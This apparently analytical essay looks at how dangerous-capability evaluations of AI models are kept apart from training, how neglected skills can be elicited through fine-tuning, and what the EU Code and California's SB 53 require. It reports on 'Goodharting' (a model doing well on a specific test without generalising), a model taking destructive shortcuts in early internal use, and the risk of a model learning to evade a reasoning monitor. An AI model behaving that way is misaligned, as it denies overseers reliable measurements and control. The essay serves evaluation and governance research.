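Counting the training episodes that involved a particular subject should take little work, because developers probably keep most of the records already. During Mythos Preview's training, a technical error gave the grading code access to the model's private reasoning in some RL environments. Anthropic was able to report that the error affected about 8% of training episodes and occurred only in computer use, office tasks and a small group of science and engineering environments. A company that can count these episodes can presumably also count those that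 involved network security.

Such records can still be incomplete or misleading. The same error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a developer may not always know exactly what its training rewarded. A list of training subjects also omits capabilities that develop as by-products, such as cyber skills that come from ordinary coding practice.

### Keeping tests apart from training

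Overlap between training and tests can raise or lower a score. Training on similar tasks raises a capability score. But if the developer has trained a model to refuse the exact requests in a safety test, the model will look safer than it is.

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gives a useful example of a check for overlap, although the tests concern how the model tends to behave, not what it can do. Anthropic uses the term "Goodharting" for a model learning to do well on a particular evaluation without behaving the same way in comparable situations. The term comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

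Anthropic excludes public test sets from training by searching for canary strings, unusual pieces of text that test creators include so that developers can recognise the test. The company also says it did not build copies or near-copies of its behaviour tests for training. These steps address direct overlap between training data and tests, but developers can overfit a model without using any test questions, by repeatedly changing the training and keeping whatever improves the score.

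To limit this, Anthropic separates its data into three parts. It reserves its broadest checks, such as audits and monitoring of real use, for finding problems. When it finds one, it builds a small, fixed test that reproduces the problem and uses it to compare possible remedies. The training data for the remedy come from a third source, unlike the other two. For instance, after staff noticed Mythos Preview taking destructive shortcuts in early internal use, the company built new training environments without repeatedly checking them against its evaluations.

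Anthropic concluded that the risk of Goodharting was low. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because the evidence is mainly a description of the company's own procedures, and Anthropic removed part of the section from the public version. Canary strings also fail when someone copies a question without the string or rewords the question.

Developers would find it harder to keep capability tests this separate. Tasks that resemble coding benchmarks also teach skills that customers pay for, so developers are unlikely to leave them out of training. It is more realistic to ask developers to search for overlap and report how closely their training tasks resemble each test.

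Evaluators can then write private tasks that differ from the training tasks in format and subject. At the prices vendors charge for ordinary training tasks, 100 of these would cost between $20,000 and $200,000. Keeping them private prevents a model from memorising them, but it could still have practised on similar tasks. But if the tasks are too unusual, they may no longer resemble the danger they are meant to measure.

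Private tasks are also hard to keep private when they run on a developer's computers. Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how they can comply with the EU's AI Act, promise not to train on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' tests without express permission.

### Testing neglected skills more thoroughly

Fine-tuning is most useful for evaluating the capabilities that the developer has trained least. The compute can be cheap, since Together AI's training run for its coding agent would have cost about $18,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Good training examples for a dangerous skill may cost more than the compute, because experts have to write them and the developer has to keep the examples and the resulting model secure.

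Fine-tuning can't bring out every skill. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, evaluators have no examples to train on for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Fine-tuning can also produce too high a score. Anthropic considered fine-tuning Mythos Preview for its secret-keeping tests, but the obvious method was to train the model against a monitor that reads its reasoning. Anthropic thought this would cause "unrealistic overperformance", because the model would learn to evade the monitor, which its normal training had not taught it to do.

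Separate scores for the parts of a task can show where a little training would help most, which the overall score doesn't show. Suppose an attack requires a model to find a flaw and then exploit it. If the model finds flaws 80% of the time and exploits 5% of those it finds, it completes 4% of attacks. Training it to find every flaw would raise that only to 5%, but training it to exploit 60% of the flaws it finds would raise it to 48%. Real models can be uneven in this way. Opus 5, for example, found flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but exploited fewer of them.

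Scoring each part separately requires more tasks, and evaluators have to decide which parts matter. The separate scores may also not reflect the difficulty of combining the parts, since a model can be good at every step and still lose track of a long operation. Conversely, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a model that is partly competent at several steps might learn the missing ones from its input while it works, so low scores on some steps don't guarantee that it will fail at the whole task.

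Models need retesting because further post-training can quickly make any of these results out of date. The Code says that 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. A developer that updates its model every six weeks has 30 business days between updates, so fully evaluating every update would take up most of that time. The Code allows lighter automated tests at chosen points, with a fuller assessment if they raise concerns.

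A light test is enough for a heavily trained skill, because the ordinary score is already a fairly good measure of it. For a neglected skill, a light test could miss a growing elicitation gap, so evaluators should occasionally repeat the fine-tuning even if the ordinary score hasn't changed. They should repeat it promptly if the developer buys training tasks in a related area.

### What the rules ask for now

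The EU Code has the most detailed requirements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. Following it does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the AI Act.

The Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation and gives fine-tuning as one possible method. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could do, and must test the model with tools like those it will have in use. If attackers could fine-tune a model, a developer that tested it only with prompts would struggle to argue that it had met this standard. But the elicitation rules don't require evaluators to put more effort into eliciting skills the developer has neglected.

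The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and possible "under-elicitation of model evaluations". In the worked example, the first is the expected jump in network attacks and the second is the 35-point gap in laboratory work. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin. It does require developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached.

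Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a "high-level description" of each model's training method and data. They must also describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how its capabilities may change. Evaluation teams, including independent ones, should receive "relevant training data" where appropriate. This could give evaluators enough information to find neglected skills. But because the description only has to be "high-level", a developer might write only that it used reinforcement learning on coding and agentic tasks, which would be of little help.

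If further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities, the developer must update its report. If the change is deliberate, it must finish the new assessment before making the changed model available on the market. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Together, these rules would catch the jump in the worked example, which a six-month timetable alone would miss.

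California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" certain safety practices. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover the thresholds for catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors and how the developer updates it. The summary lists no minimum standard for elicitation, no safety margin and no duty to disclose training targets.

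Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the California law does not require a developer's commitments to be sufficient. In principle, a company could publish a statement that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, though customers and the press would criticize it. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its objection reflects an important difference from the EU Code, which sets a standard for testing, while California mainly requires developers to describe their own.

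OpenAI wrote one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. It keeps the company's rule that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound, and promises "appropriate safety margins". It gives no number for these margins but explains one way to apply them, which is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't rule out that it has. The company's statement about Astra followed this approach. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May 2026, it said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. By August, it was rewriting that framework too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

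Anthropic published its report on Mythos Preview under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report discloses its elicitation methods, including that most of the tests of covert abilities involved no fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) had earlier compared eight developers' practices with the EU's elicitation standard. It noted that Anthropic had varied the amount of computation in its cyber and weapons tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the methods the EU standard suggests.

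Barnett and Thiergart report that the first versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's policy explicitly discussed a "safety buffer", the idea that a model will show warning signs well before it becomes dangerous, so regular tests give the developer time to respond. Google DeepMind was using version 3.0 of its framework in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

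Barnett and Thiergart object that the warning signs may come too late, or at the same time as the danger. Deliberate training makes this more likely. If a developer starts to train for a skill it had neglected, the model could pass both the warning level and the danger level between two tests. A buffer based on how quickly the skill improved in the past would be too small, because the earlier models were not trained for it.

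### Trade secrets and cost

Developers want to keep their training priorities secret from rivals. The EU Code lets developers remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish, and California's law also allows redactions for trade secrets, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

However, evaluators can use this information without making it public. The Code requires outside evaluators who need confidential information to agree to protect it. Anthropic already does something similar with passages it removes from its risk reports. It shows them to an internal review team and plans to show them to some external reviewers, who can also comment on whether it was right to remove them. This is a good model for disclosing training targets, though it would be more convincing if someone other than the developer chose the reviewers.

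To decide where to fine-tune, evaluators mostly need to know whether the developer trained a skill heavily, lightly or not at all, and whether it filtered the relevant data. They don't need the training recipe, which would be much more useful to a competitor than these broad categories. The categories could still help an attacker, because a list of neglected skills in an open model would show where a little training might achieve the most. That is a reason to give the list to evaluators and regulators but keep it out of the public report.

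The cost objection is strongest for small developers. Fine-tuning a model for every conceivable danger would be expensive, and most of the results would be uninteresting. But a developer can start with a cheap, easy version of each test. If the model fails that version even after some fine-tuning, a more expensive test can usually wait. The developer can then spend most of its budget on skills that could cause severe harm and have had little training. The Code also allows simpler compliance for smaller companies and encourages developers to share evaluation methods.

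The Code also saves money in a riskier way, by reducing the testing requirements for a model that appears no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment. This comparison rests partly on similar or lower scores on lightweight benchmarks. Two models can have the same score and respond very differently to fine-tuning, as the two skills did in the worked example. The Code also requires that there be no known differences between the models that could materially increase the risk. Developers should count differences in what they trained for among these.

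Competition makes developers less willing to fine-tune their models thoroughly for evaluations. A developer that does so is more likely to find a dangerous skill and have to delay its release, while a rival that tests only with prompts may get a low score and release its model sooner. A shared minimum standard for elicitation would reduce the rival's advantage, provided someone outside the companies checks that they meet it.
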